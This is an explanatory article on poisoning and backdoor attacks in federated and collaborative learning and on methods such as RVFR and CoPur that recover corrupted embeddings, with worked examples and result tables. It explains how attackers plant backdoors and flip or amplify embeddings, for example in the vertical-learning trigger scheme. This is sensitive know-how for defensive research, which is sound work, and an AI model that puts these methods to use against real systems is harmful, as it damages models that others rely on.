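# Recovering corrupted intermediate data in federated and collaborative learning under poisoning attacks

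## What participants exchange, how it is poisoned and what recovery means

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. These holders, called participants (or clients, agents or workers in some papers), send a central server intermediate data instead of raw records. Intermediate data are numbers that participants compute from their records, such as proposed changes to the model's weights. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for models that learn from what people type and photograph on their phones. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks, companies now use federated learning for next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, for personalising Apple's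 Siri and for rating the credit of small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank.

The server never sees the participants' records, so it cannot directly check the numbers they send. Someone who controls a participant can send false numbers to damage or steer the model, which the literature calls poisoning. The usual defence is to detect the false numbers and discard them. Some recovery methods go further and try to restore the value an honest participant would have sent, or at least replace it with a usable one. Others repair a model that has already been trained on poisoned values. How much any of these methods can recover depends on what other information the server holds that overlaps with the corrupted value, which varies considerably between types of system.

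### Four settings

In horizontal federated learning, participants hold different samples with the same kinds of features: many phones, each with its own user's typing. A round in the scheme of McMahan and colleagues starts when the server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current weights, w_t. Participant k trains the whole model for a few passes over its own n_k examples and returns new weights w_k. The server then takes the weighted average Σ (n_k/n) w_k, where n is the total number of examples, and that average is the model for the next round. If three participants hold 100, 100 and 200 examples, their results count for a quarter, a quarter and a half. The update is the change w_k − w_t. (If each participant takes a single gradient step on all its data, sending the gradient amounts to the same thing.)

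In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different information about the same people. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank with credit histories and a retailer with shopping histories. *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mall that wants to predict what its customers will buy and brings in a bank and a video platform. The three first match their records, by common IDs or through an encrypted comparison. Each then runs its own bottom model, which turns its features of a customer into an embedding, a vector of numbers. A top model combines all the embeddings of that customer to make the prediction. The mall holds the labels, which record whether the customer bought, and the top model runs either at the mall or on a trusted server.

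Split federated learning also divides data horizontally, but it cuts the network in two. Participants run only the first layers and send the resulting embeddings, which this literature calls smashed data, to a server that runs the rest. Plain split learning did this with one participant at a time. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) let all participants work in parallel and added a second server that averages their first layers. It was meant for hospitals and small medical devices that could not run a full network. According to *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026), one drawback is that the choice of where to cut the network shifts the balance between performance and privacy. Another is that constant traffic between participant and server can cause delays.

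In collaborative inference, several participants send embeddings of one input to a server, which makes a joint prediction with an already trained model. *CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studied a case where the participants are sensors in a phone and a watch (accelerometers, microphone, location and so on) and the server works out whether the user is sitting. This resembles the prediction phase of vertical learning, except that the server's owner also owns the sensors and can guard them during training, so the defender can count on a clean model and clean examples to learn from. In vertical learning the other parties are outsiders, and a malicious one will probably attack during training as well.

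| Setting | Each participant holds | Participant runs | Server runs | Up to the server | Back to the participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | its own samples, same features | the whole model | averaging | update | new weights |
| Vertical | its own features of shared samples | bottom model | top model | embedding | gradient for that embedding |
| Split federated | its own samples, same features | first layers | remaining layers, averaging | embeddings, usually labels, first-layer weights | gradients, averaged first layers |
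| Collaborative inference | its own features of one input | finished bottom model | finished top model | embedding | no gradients |

### One training step, forward and back

*VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a training step in vertical federated learning. The server selects a batch of samples. Participant i feeds its features x_i through its bottom model B_i and sends the embedding h_i = B_i(x_i) to the server. The server concatenates the embeddings into h = [h_1, …, h_N], computes the prediction T(h) with the top model T, and compares it with the label to get a loss L. It then updates the top model and sends each participant the gradient ∂L/∂h_i, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in each number in the embedding. The participant uses the chain rule to compute the gradient for its own weights and updates them. Participants never receive the labels or each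 other's embeddings.

The gradients the server sends back spread poison from one participant to the others. Because the top model computes its prediction from the whole of h, the gradient for one participant's embedding generally depends on all the other embeddings. If the bank sends a corrupted embedding, the mall and the video platform receive gradients that the server calculated from it, and they train their honest bottom models on those gradients. Because of this risk, *RVFR*, a 2021 paper on vertical learning by Liu, Xie and colleagues, has the server train with each participant separately first.

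A split federated step has the same forward and backward passes, plus an averaging stage. *MISA* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with two servers. The second server broadcasts the first layers, and each participant uses them to compute embeddings of its own samples, which it uploads with their labels to the main server. The main server finishes the forward pass, returns the gradients for the embeddings and combines the top-model gradients from all participants into one update. The participants then adjust their first layers and send them to the second server, which merges them. Samples from different participants never share a forward pass, so poison travels through the shared weights. Participants cannot change the top model directly, but the main server computes every update to it from the embeddings and labels they supply.

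A participant may also keep the last few layers, so that the server runs only the middle of the network and receives no labels. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, call this the U-shaped variant. It protects the labels but leaves a defender on the server with less information.

### Where corruption enters

*HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) describes four points of attack in split federated learning. An attacker can shift a label, replacing class y with (y + δ) mod C, where C is the number of classes. It can alter the input, so that the participant computes its embedding from x + δ instead of x. It can also alter the embedding directly, or alter the weights of the first layers before the averaging stage. An attacker can do several of these at once.

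An attacker has fewer options in the other settings. In vertical learning the server holds the labels, so a malicious participant can corrupt only inputs and embeddings. In horizontal learning the server receives only an update, however the attacker produced it. Zhang and colleagues separate data poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the examples and then trains on them, from model poisoning, where it interferes with the training or writes a false update. A participant can also do harm by sending nothing, which can happen without malice if a sensor breaks, so Liu and colleagues include missing embeddings in the *CoPur* threat model.

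Where an attack enters limits what recovery can mean. If an attacker flipped a label, the embedding paired with it may be correct, and replacing the embedding does not repair the damage. If the attacker altered the input, the participant computed correctly on false data, so repeating the computation on the same input reproduces the poisoned result. For recovery, the true value is the one an honest participant would have sent from unpoisoned data.

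An attacker can also change an embedding far more than it can usually change an image in the better-known attacks on image classifiers. Changes to an image usually have to be too small for a person to notice, but people don't look at embeddings, so an attacker can multiply one by a thousand unless the server checks.

### Damage, backdoors and timing

Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model fail at everything. It can be very crude. In the sign-flipping attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, a participant computes its gradient g and sends −λg, which pushes the model away from the solution. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025), a survey of attacks on split learning, defines targeted poisoning as making the model wrong about one chosen class while the others stay accurate.

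A backdoor is a planted rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen label when an input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally. In the standard example, a self-driving car reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a certain sticker on it. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the chosen label. They report it alongside ordinary accuracy, which barely changes. Defenders therefore can't detect a good backdoor from ordinary test results, as they can an untargeted attack.

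Planting one in vertical learning takes some ingenuity, since the attacker can't relabel anything. Cho and colleagues explain how it works. During training the attacker puts its trigger only into samples that already belong to the target class, so the top model comes to associate the two. At prediction time it puts the trigger into samples of other classes. (The attacker has to know or guess which training samples belong to the target class. A small set of labelled examples is enough to make the guesses.)

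A backdoor therefore requires the attacker to act both during training and at prediction time. Other attacks happen only at prediction time, against a model that nobody has tampered with. The malicious participants choose embeddings that, combined with the honest ones, bring the top model's output as close as possible to a label they want. These attacks are easier to recover from in one respect, because they harm only that prediction and a corrected embedding undoes all of the harm, whereas damage done in training stays in the weights after the attacker has left.

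### The malicious share

The malicious share is the fraction of participants that an attacker controls. Wan and colleagues use a default of 20 per cent, or 20 attackers among 100 participants. Nearly all the work on defence assumes an honest majority, meaning a malicious share below one half, and Cho and colleagues make that assumption explicit for vertical learning. The assumption is needed because a server with no other evidence can't tell which group to believe when honest and dishonest participants are equal in number. It is especially restrictive in vertical learning, where there are often few parties. It allows no attackers when the only parties are a bank and a retailer, and only one among the mall, the bank and the video platform.

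The share of participants that are malicious is different from the share of samples each of them poisons. A malicious bank might tamper with the data for one customer in fifty and report the rest correctly. The *RVFR* paper by Liu and colleagues uses a separate symbol for each share, since a method can rely on few participants corrupting any one sample or on each malicious participant poisoning few samples.

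Defenders also assume that the server is honest. Khan and Michalas catalogue attacks by the server too, but a recovery method that runs on the server does not protect against them.

### Robust averaging, and why it stops at updates

Suppose four honest participants in horizontal learning propose values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one weight, and an attacker proposes 100. The mean is 20.8, whereas the mean of the honest values is 1.0. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one attacker who knows the other participants' vectors can force any result it likes from a fixed weighted sum in which every participant has a nonzero coefficient. The attacker sends a vector that cancels everyone else's contribution and adds the result it wants.

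Robust averaging replaces the mean with a rule that is harder for attackers to skew. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately, here 1.0. The trimmed mean drops a set fraction of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest; dropping one at each end gives about 1.03. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both for distributed training in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one whole vector. With n participants of whom at most f are malicious, it scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the vector with the lowest score. If the score included every distance, a few attackers could send remote vectors to shift the centre of the whole group, and an accomplice could submit a vector exactly at that centre and be selected. Krum's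 guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so ten participants can include at most three attackers. A variant in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) allows any f below n/2, which raises that limit to four.

All these rules assume that honest participants are estimating the same thing. Blanchard and colleagues formalize this by treating honest vectors as independent random draws whose mean is the true gradient. Phones with different users satisfy that assumption only loosely, but each position in an update still refers to the same weight on every phone.

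Robust aggregation assumes that participants send comparable vectors, which isn't the case in vertical learning. The seventh number in the bank's embedding summarises something about credit, while the seventh in the video platform's summarises something about viewing habits, so their median is meaningless. The two vectors may not even have the same length. Krum would keep one participant's embedding and discard the rest, including honest ones, but the top model needs all of them. Liu and colleagues state in *CoPur* that robust aggregation is not applicable here. Hu, Chen and Wang add in *FILTER* that the server in vertical learning doesn't control the entire model, which rules out other standard defences too.

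Split federated learning falls in between. Xie and Lyu argue that federated defences fit it badly because they assume complete model updates, which the server never receives. Their argument holds for the embeddings, but a robust rule can still merge the first-layer weights and the top-model gradients, and Wan and colleagues' description of the system allows for one in both places. Embeddings from different participants can at least be compared as a population, since all participants run nearly the same first layers on the same kind of data. But each embedding represents a different sample, so if ten honest hospitals each send the embedding of a different patient's scan, the server does not have ten estimates of the same embedding.

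The embeddings in a vertical system are correlated, however, because all three describe the same customer. The mall's data about a person therefore gives some evidence about the bank's data.

The usual tool for capturing that correlation is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reproduce it. An encoder E compresses the joined embedding h into a shorter code, and a decoder D rebuilds a full-length vector from the code. Training adjusts both until D(E(h)) is close to h on many clean examples. The code is too short to represent every possible vector, so the network must rely on regularities in the data, such as certain spending patterns at the mall tending to go with certain balances at the bank. It reproduces a joined vector that fits these regularities almost unchanged but usually alters one with a forged part, so the distance between input and output measures the misfit.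 A masked autoencoder, the kind that Cho and colleagues use, trains with some participants' parts blanked out and learns to fill them in from the rest. If the training examples include poisoned embeddings, an autoencoder may learn to reproduce the poison as well.

### Five responses to a corrupted value

Papers use "recovery" and "purification" to mean different things. Xie and Lyu, for instance, use "recovery" to mean replacing a poisoned embedding with a generated one. It helps to sort responses to poisoning by the information they use.

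Exact recovery means obtaining the value that an honest participant would have sent. A server can do this if other machines hold the same data and repeat the computation. Blanchard and colleagues considered having every worker process the same data but dismissed the idea because the extra computation defeats the purpose of distributing the work. In federated learning, it would also mean sharing private records. The alternative is to rely on strong redundancy between participants. If clean joined embeddings occupy only a small part of the space of possible vectors, and few participants lie, only one clean vector may be consistent with what the honest participants sent. In the extreme case where every sensor should report the same reading, the majority reading is the correct one.

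Estimation from other evidence uses the same overlap when there is too little of it to determine the value. A network might reconstruct much of the income information in the bank's embedding from a customer's shopping and viewing. However, no amount of training can recover information that only the bank had, such as a loan the customer took out last week.

With substitution, the server replaces the corrupted value with a plausible generated one, without claiming to recover the original. The replacement is based on what clean embeddings generally look like, perhaps for a given class, and contains no information about the particular sample. This may not matter much during training, since the model needs good examples but not any specific patient's. At prediction time it makes the replacement useless, because a doctor can't diagnose a real patient from an invented patient's embedding.

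Discarding bad values only requires identifying them. This is easy in horizontal learning, where the server averages the remaining updates. It is harder in vertical learning, because removing an embedding leaves a gap in a fixed-length input. The server must then fill the gap with zeros, drop the sample, or use a top model that can handle missing values.

Operators repair the trained model when they discover poisoning after it has already affected the weights. Repair works on the whole model instead of single values, and it uses earlier versions of the model, the updates that participants sent in each round, and a list of the malicious participants. In the original design of federated learning, however, McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates once the server had applied them, and argued that they should be ephemeral to protect privacy. An operator who wants the option of repair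 has to decide to keep the updates before any poisoning occurs.

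## Separating true embeddings from corruption with a learned subspace

The embeddings that the mall, the bank and the video platform send about one customer overlap in what they describe, and an attacker who controls only the bank can change only the bank's part. Two methods use both facts to try to recover exactly what the bank should have sent. Liu and colleagues presented the first, RVFR (robust vertical federated learning via feature subspace recovery), at a workshop in 2021. They designed it for vertical learning in which attackers may be present from the first round. Four of the five researchers followed it in 2022 with CoPur, which applies the same idea to collaborative inference, where the model has already finished training.

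### Splitting the received vector in two

The server joins the embeddings from M participants into one vector h, where block i is the part that participant i sent. Both papers write h = l + e, where l holds the embeddings that honest participants would have sent and e is the corruption. Any l satisfies this equation for some e, but two assumptions narrow the choice.

Clean vectors fill only a small part of the available space. For example, joining three embeddings of 32 numbers each gives a vector of 96 numbers, but perhaps ten facts about the customer (income, age, household size and so on) determine nearly all of those numbers. The clean vectors then lie on or near a ten-dimensional surface in the 96-dimensional space. The papers call this surface a manifold or a feature subspace, and an autoencoder can learn it from examples. A vector l lies on the surface if the encoder E and decoder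 D reproduce it unchanged, that is, if D(E(l)) = l.

The other assumption is that few participants lie, so e is zero in most blocks. This property, called block sparsity, limits how many blocks an attacker can change but not how much the attacker can change each one.

Together the assumptions suggest looking for the point on the surface that disagrees with the received vector in as few blocks as possible:

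minimise Σᵢ 1{[h − l]ᵢ ≠ 0} over all l with D(E(l)) = l

The term 1{·} equals 1 if block i differs and 0 if it matches, so the sum counts the corrupted blocks. Unfortunately this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a general method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the count with the total size of the disagreements:

minimise Σᵢ ‖[h − l]ᵢ‖₂ over the same l

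Here ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. The lengths are summed without squaring, so the result behaves more like a median than a mean. If they were squared, one huge disagreement would add so much to the sum that the best answer would move towards the attacker to reduce it.

### Three participants on a line

Suppose three participants each send one number, and in clean data the three numbers are always equal. The surface is then the line through the origin and (1,1,1). The true values are (2,2,2), but the third participant sends 20, so the server receives (2,2,20).

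Projection moves the received vector, (2,2,20), to the nearest point on the line, which is the average, (8,8,8). That point fits the learned surface perfectly but is wrong in every block, including the two that were right before. The block-norm method instead chooses the t that minimises |2 − t| + |2 − t| + |20 − t|. The sum is 24 at t = 8 and reaches its minimum of 18 at t = 2, so the method returns (2,2,2).

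If the attacker sends 200 instead, projection gives (68,68,68) and the block-norm method still gives (2,2,2). The CoPur paper shows that this holds for any flat surface. Projecting h gives l + Pe, where P is the projection, so the error, Pe, grows in proportion to the corruption. Projection removes the corruption completely only if the corruption is at right angles to the surface.

The block-norm method fails when two colluders both send 20. The server receives (2,20,20). The sum is 36 at t = 2 but only 18 at t = 20, so the method returns (20,20,20), replacing the only honest participant's value with the colluders' value.

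A single attacker can also succeed if the attacker's number varies much more than the others along the surface. Take the line through (0.1,0.1,1), on which the third number varies ten times as much as the others. The true point is now (0.2,0.2,2), and the third participant again sends 20. The true point differs from the received values by 18, all of it in the third block. The point (2,2,20) differs by 1.8 in each of the honest blocks, or 3.6 in total, so the method returns (2,2,20) instead of the true point.

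| Line | Truth | Received | Projection | Block norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 20) | (8, 8, 8) | (2, 2, 2) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 20, 20) | (14, 14, 14) | (20, 20, 20) |
| (0.1, 0.1, 1) | (0.2, 0.2, 2) | (0.2, 0.2, 20) | about (2, 2, 19.6) | (2, 2, 20) |

On a line, the block-norm method computes a weighted median. Each participant's number corresponds to a position on the line, and the participant's weight is how strongly its block responds to movement along the line. The third participant has a third of the weight in the first case and five sixths in the last. The outcome depends on whether the attackers hold more than half the weight, which can be determined from the number of attackers only when all participants have equal weight.

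The wrong answer in the last row is partly due to the relaxation. Counting corrupted blocks would have given the right answer, since the true point disagrees with the received vector in one block and the attacker's point disagrees in two. But if the line ran through (0,0,1), counting would fail as well. The third participant, like the bank that alone knows about last week's loan, would then be the only one with any information about the position, and (0,0,20) would be as valid as (0,0,2).

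### When the answer is exact

The theorems on exact recovery in both papers rest on the same short argument. Let v be the difference between the truth and some other point on the surface. Moving from the truth to that other point raises the cost of each honest block from zero to ‖vᵢ‖. In a corrupted block the move may lower the cost, but by no more than ‖vᵢ‖. So the truth is the cheapest point on the surface if, for every v,

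Σ ‖vᵢ‖ over honest blocks > Σ ‖vᵢ‖ over corrupted blocks

This condition does not depend on the values the attackers send, so if it holds, the server recovers the true vector exactly whether an attacker sends 20 or 20 million. The full theorem requires the inequality to hold for every possible group of q corrupted participants, because nobody knows in advance which ones the attackers will choose. Once they have chosen, recovery requires it only for that group.

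Liu and colleagues say the condition favors differences that are not "spiky", meaning differences that spread over many blocks instead of sitting in one. They measure this with a leverage constant, the smallest share of any difference that the honest blocks can hold. A value above one half is enough for exact recovery. On the line through (1,1,1), the constant is two thirds with one attacker and one third with two. On the line through (0.1,0.1,1), it is one sixth with one attacker. In the extreme case where all participants hold identical embeddings, the constant is 0.9 if a tenth of them are attackers, and the method tolerates almost any minority of attackers.

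Real systems lie somewhere in between, and it is hard to find out where. The *Supplemental Material for CoPur* shows how to calculate the constant only in extreme cases such as identical embeddings. An algorithm exists for the corresponding quantity in linear regression, but it is very slow, and the paper leaves extending it to future work. An operator who trains a CoPur system therefore knows that it can tolerate some number of attackers but can't compute that number.

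### Learning the surface from poisoned samples

In the methods so far, the server starts with a known surface. In vertical federated learning, it has to learn the surface from embeddings that malicious participants may have poisoned. RVFR handles this in four stages.

The method starts with "quarantine training." The server connects to one participant at a time and trains that participant's bottom model together with a temporary top model that takes only this participant's embedding. The gradients sent to the mall therefore don't depend on anything the bank has sent, so poison can't spread between them, though the bank's bottom model may still contain a backdoor. When training with a participant finishes, the server records its final embedding of every training sample. Isolation probably has a drawback, because each bottom model learns to predict the label on its own and may fail to capture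 information that is useful only in combination with another party's.

In the second stage, the server disconnects from all participants and arranges the recorded embeddings in a matrix H, with one column per training sample. This stage relies on a different kind of sparsity. Most columns of H are entirely clean because an attacker who wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs poisons only a few samples.

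The mathematics comes from robust principal component analysis (robust PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the flat subspace closest to a set of points in squared distance, and a single bad point can tilt it arbitrarily. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, split the data matrix into L + E, where L has low rank (its columns lie in a subspace of few dimensions) and E is zero except in a few columns. Minimising the rank of L plus the number of nonzero columns in E is intractable, so they minimise the sum of L's singular values plus λ times the sum of the lengths of E's columns, a convex problem that can be solved efficiently. *Robust Subspace Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, calls the sum of column lengths a common stand-in for this kind of group sparsity. This sum has the same form as the sum of block norms, but its groups are samples instead of participants.

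Xu and colleagues proved that their method finds the clean subspace exactly if the poisoned share of samples, b, satisfies

b/(1 − b) ≤ 9/(121 × μ × r)

where r is the rank and μ is the incoherence, a measure of how evenly the samples support each direction of the subspace. The best value is 1. It is large when one or two samples are the only evidence for some direction, because an attacker who poisoned those samples could invent the direction or hide it. At μ = 1, the bound allows about 6.9 per cent of samples to be poisoned if the rank is 1, and about 0.7 per cent if the rank is 10. In a training set of 60,000 samples that is roughly 4,150 and 440. If every sample also contains a little noise, the constant 9/121 shrinks to 9/1024, and the second figure falls to about 50. The bound is a sufficient condition, so the method may work well beyond it. (Xu and colleagues also show that at a share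 of 1/(r + 1), or 9 per cent for rank 10, no algorithm can succeed without further assumptions.)

These limits are low for an attacker who can choose how much to poison. In a 2024 test of a different defence, Cho and colleagues gave attackers who knew the labels a poisoning budget of 50 per cent. If that means half the samples of the target class, it is 5 per cent of a training set with ten equal classes, or seven times what the bound allows at rank 10. The bound also covers all poisoned samples together, so two malicious participants who poison different samples reach it twice as fast.

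Embeddings from neural networks rarely lie on a flat subspace, so Liu and colleagues replaced robust PCA with a robust autoencoder, which can learn a curved surface. It minimises

‖E(L)‖₂,₁ + λ‖(H − L)ᵀ‖₂,₁ with L = D(E(L))

Here E(L) is the encoder's output for the clean part L. The first term is the sum of each code dimension's length across all samples, which pushes unneeded dimensions to zero and keeps the surface low-dimensional. The second term is the sum of the column lengths of the part the autoencoder does not reconstruct, so a few samples can be excluded entirely. In practice, training replaces the constraint with a penalty and alternates between updating L and updating the network.

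They proved that this procedure finds the same subspace as robust PCA if the autoencoder is linear, has orthonormal weights and has a code length equal to the true rank. They have no such proof for curved surfaces. Their experiment used networks with nonlinear activation functions, so the proof is a reason to think the design is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee the result.

In vertical learning, a poisoned sample is corrupt only in the malicious participants' blocks, so the server can use the other blocks to restore it. This would be impossible if the entire column were corrupt, as Xu and colleagues point out. For each sample, the third stage minimises the sum of block norms, Σᵢ ‖[h − D(E(l))]ᵢ‖₂, to find the point on the surface that agrees best with what the honest participants sent. In the fourth stage, the server trains the final top model on these purified embeddings and the labels.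 At prediction time, it repeats the third stage for each new input and passes the result to the top model.

The theorem for the third stage assumes that the autoencoder has captured the true surface, which is the purpose of the second stage. It also requires that the condition on v above holds and that more than half the participants are honest on the given sample.

### Purifying an input with missing blocks

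CoPur assumes an easier setting, in which the operator can guard the sensors during training. The server can then train an ordinary autoencoder on clean embeddings by minimising the reconstruction error. It trains the top model on the autoencoder's outputs, so that the purified embeddings the model receives later are similar to those it was trained on.

Some participants may send nothing at prediction time. CoPur sums the block norms only over the set Ω of participants that sent something, but it requires the whole vector to stay near the surface. This requirement determines the missing blocks, so the estimate is complete. In the three-participant example, (2,2,–) gives (2,2,2).

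When blocks are missing but none are false, recovery is exact as long as no two surface points agree on every block that arrived. Recovery is much harder when some blocks are missing and others are false. If the server receives (2,20,–), every t between 2 and 20 gives the same total error of 18, so the method has no basis for choosing among them. The theorem therefore requires that fewer than half of the participants who sent something be liars. This means that silencing an honest participant helps the attackers almost as much as recruiting another liar.

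A real autoencoder never reproduces clean embeddings perfectly. CoPur allows for a total error of δ and looks for

minimise Σ ‖[h − l]ᵢ‖₂ over i in Ω, with Σᵢ ‖[D(E(l)) − l]ᵢ‖₂ ≤ δ over all i

Recovery is then approximate. The purified embedding is guaranteed to lie within a distance Δ of the one the server would have computed from honest embeddings, provided that, for any two surface points more than Δ apart, the total difference across the honest blocks exceeds that across the corrupted blocks by more than 2δ. This bound still doesn't depend on the size of the attack. On the line through (1,1,1) with one attacker, Δ = 2√3 δ, or about 3.5 times the autoencoder's error.

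The server first searches along the surface by gradient descent, for at most 100 iterations, to find a good starting point. It then lets the estimate leave the surface slightly, with a heavy penalty for doing so, and ten more iterations are enough. Finally, it passes the estimate through the autoencoder once more and gives the result to the top model. The masked autoencoder of Cho and colleagues fills in a missing part in a single pass through a network, whereas CoPur runs a new search for every input. The search took a few seconds per sample on one graphics card, which is acceptable for choosing a song but slow for anything that needs an immediate answer.

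### Results for RVFR

Liu and colleagues tested RVFR on NUS-WIDE, a dataset of web images with 634 image features and 1,000 text features per sample. With two participants, one held the image features and the other held the text features; with four, two shared the image features and two shared the text features. The last participant was always malicious and wanted the model to classify a sample as "buildings" whenever its final text feature equalled 1. To plant this backdoor, it replaced the gradients for its poisoned samples with the gradient for a sample it knew belonged to the "buildings" class.

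| Participants | Measure | No defence | Noise on gradients | Sparse gradients | RVFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | attack success rate | 99.3% | 35.3% | 23.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | ordinary accuracy | 86.6% | 82.4% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| 4 | attack success rate | 49.3% | 31.7% | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| 4 | ordinary accuracy | 86.4% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 83.5% |

RVFR stopped far more attacks than either alternative, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.4 points with two participants and 2.9 with four. About half of the drop in attack success rate from 99.3 to 3.6 per cent came from adding two honest participants, which reduced the rate to 49.3 per cent without the defence.

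The theorem does not cover the most impressive of these results, the fall from 99.3 to 9.5 per cent. It requires more than half of the participants to be honest, which with two participants means both. One explanation for the success is the weighting from the example. If the image block responds more strongly than the text block to movement along the surface, an honest image participant outweighs a malicious text participant. The same system would then fail against an attacker who held the images. The attacker was always in the last position, with the text, so the results can't show whether this explanation is right.

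The table also doesn't establish whether RVFR recovered anything. A low attack success rate shows that triggered inputs no longer received the label "buildings", but they may have received another wrong label. The paper doesn't report how often they received the right one.

### Results for CoPur

The CoPur experiments do measure this, mainly through robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the system classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues used NUS-WIDE again, with four participants, and ExtraSensory, a set of phone and watch recordings. They took one user's data from ExtraSensory, with 1,721 training samples and 465 test samples, and divided the sensors among ten participants. The task was to tell whether the user was sitting.

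They ran two kinds of attack. In the targeted attack, the malicious participant knows the top model and everyone else's embeddings. It uses the model's gradients to find an embedding, with no limit on size, that produces the label it wants. They invented the second, the feature-flipping attack, for this paper. In this attack, the malicious participant needs to know only its own true embedding lᵢ, and sends −A × lᵢ, where A is an amplification factor such as 10.

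Projection can't remove the corruption that flipping introduces. This corruption is −(1 + A)lᵢ, which points opposite to the true embedding and so is strongly correlated with the surface. In the example, a third participant who flips 2 into −20 moves the projection to about (−5.3, −5.3, −5.3), which has the wrong sign in every block. The block-norm method still returns (2, 2, 2).

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent when the last participant attacks, with A = 10 for the flipping attack. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the embeddings 1,000 times and takes the majority prediction. Adversarial training includes attacked examples in the training data. Randomised ablation predicts from random subsets of the participants and takes a vote, so it is a form of discarding.

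| Defence | NUS-WIDE, targeted | NUS-WIDE, flipping | ExtraSensory, targeted | ExtraSensory, flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 68.4 | 40.4 | 69.6 |
| Projection | 81.3 | 64.3 | 53.6 | 75.0 |
| Randomised smoothing | 41.8 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 70.4 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 80.8 | 19.8 | 78.9 |
| Randomised ablation | 65.3 | 77.2 | 59.6 | 69.7 |
| CoPur | 83.7 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 82.6 |

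CoPur scored highest in every column, but its lead varied widely. Simple projection was only 2.4 points behind against the targeted attack on NUS-WIDE. Against flipping on the same data, projection did worse than no defence, and adversarial training came within 1.3 points of CoPur. CoPur's lead was clearest in the targeted attack on ExtraSensory, where it scored 79.0 per cent with a spread of 5 points between runs. Projection scored 53.6 with a spread of nearly 36, which suggests that it worked in some runs and failed in others. Without any attack, CoPur reached 85.7 per cent on ExtraSensory and the undefended system 83.5, so purification did not reduce performance there.

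Comparing the embeddings themselves gives more direct evidence of recovery. For almost all of the first 1,000 NUS-WIDE test samples under the flipping attack, CoPur's repaired embedding was closer than projection's to the one the server would have computed without an attack.

CoPur's lead over projection shrank when blocks were missing. When one NUS-WIDE participant ran the targeted attack and another, which held image features, sent nothing, CoPur fell to 71.8 per cent and projection to 70.7, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. On ExtraSensory, accuracy depended on which sensors were missing. With one participant running the targeted attack, CoPur scored 81.1 per cent when the audio and phone-state sensors were missing, but 71.6 when the audio and the phone's accelerometer were missing. An accelerometer gives better evidence of sitting than a battery level does, and the remaining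 sensors could not fully replace it.

Another experiment on ExtraSensory increased the number of attackers, using flipping with A = 10. CoPur's robust accuracy stayed high with three malicious participants out of ten and fell clearly with four, though it remained above that of the other defences. Four out of ten is less than half, but the decline fits the theory, in which the limit of one half applies only when all participants hold the same information.

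The theorem probably doesn't certify even the easier tests. On NUS-WIDE, each embedding had 60 numbers and the autoencoder's code had 150. If the decoder really uses all 150 dimensions, the 120 numbers from any two participants are too few to fix a point on the surface. Some pairs of surface points must then agree in those two blocks and differ only in the other two. An attacker who controls whichever of those other two blocks differs more can move the estimate from one point to the other. By the same count, the guarantee on ExtraSensory, with ten embeddings of 32 numbers, can't extend to every group of three attackers. Actual embeddings may well be more redundant than the code length implies, which would explain why the method did well anyway. In that case, though, its success is an experimental finding about these two datasets, so it matters which attacks were tested. The targeted attack,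 as defined in the paper, follows the gradients of the top model and does not account for the purification step. The experiments did not include an adaptive attack that searches for the surface's weak directions.

### Later tests

Both sets of results come from the papers that proposed the methods, and attacks have improved since. The backdoor in the RVFR experiment succeeded 49.3 per cent of the time against four undefended participants. In 2024 Cho and colleagues ran two newer backdoors on NUS-WIDE, also with one attacker among four, and both succeeded almost every time when the attacker knew the labels. RVFR's 3.6 per cent is therefore a result against a fairly weak attack. Cho and colleagues compared their defence with pruning, added noise and similar general techniques, but not with RVFR or CoPur.

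The CoPur experiments also fixed the malicious participants in advance, but a real attacker may be able to choose which participants to corrupt. In *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a prediction-time attack that corrupts different groups of participants in turn, observes how often the attack succeeds with each group, and concentrates on the most effective one. Against a block-norm method, this search could lead the attacker to the participants with the most weight.

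*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest benchmark re-examining these defences so far. It tested eight of them under identical settings, on datasets that divide naturally between parties. None reliably restored the correct predictions on triggered inputs, not even those whose designers had claimed they would. Defences often blocked the attacker's label but left the input with another wrong one, a possibility that RVFR's table can't exclude. Results also depended heavily on details such as the optimiser and the depth of the top model, so figures from one laboratory's settings may not carry over to another's.

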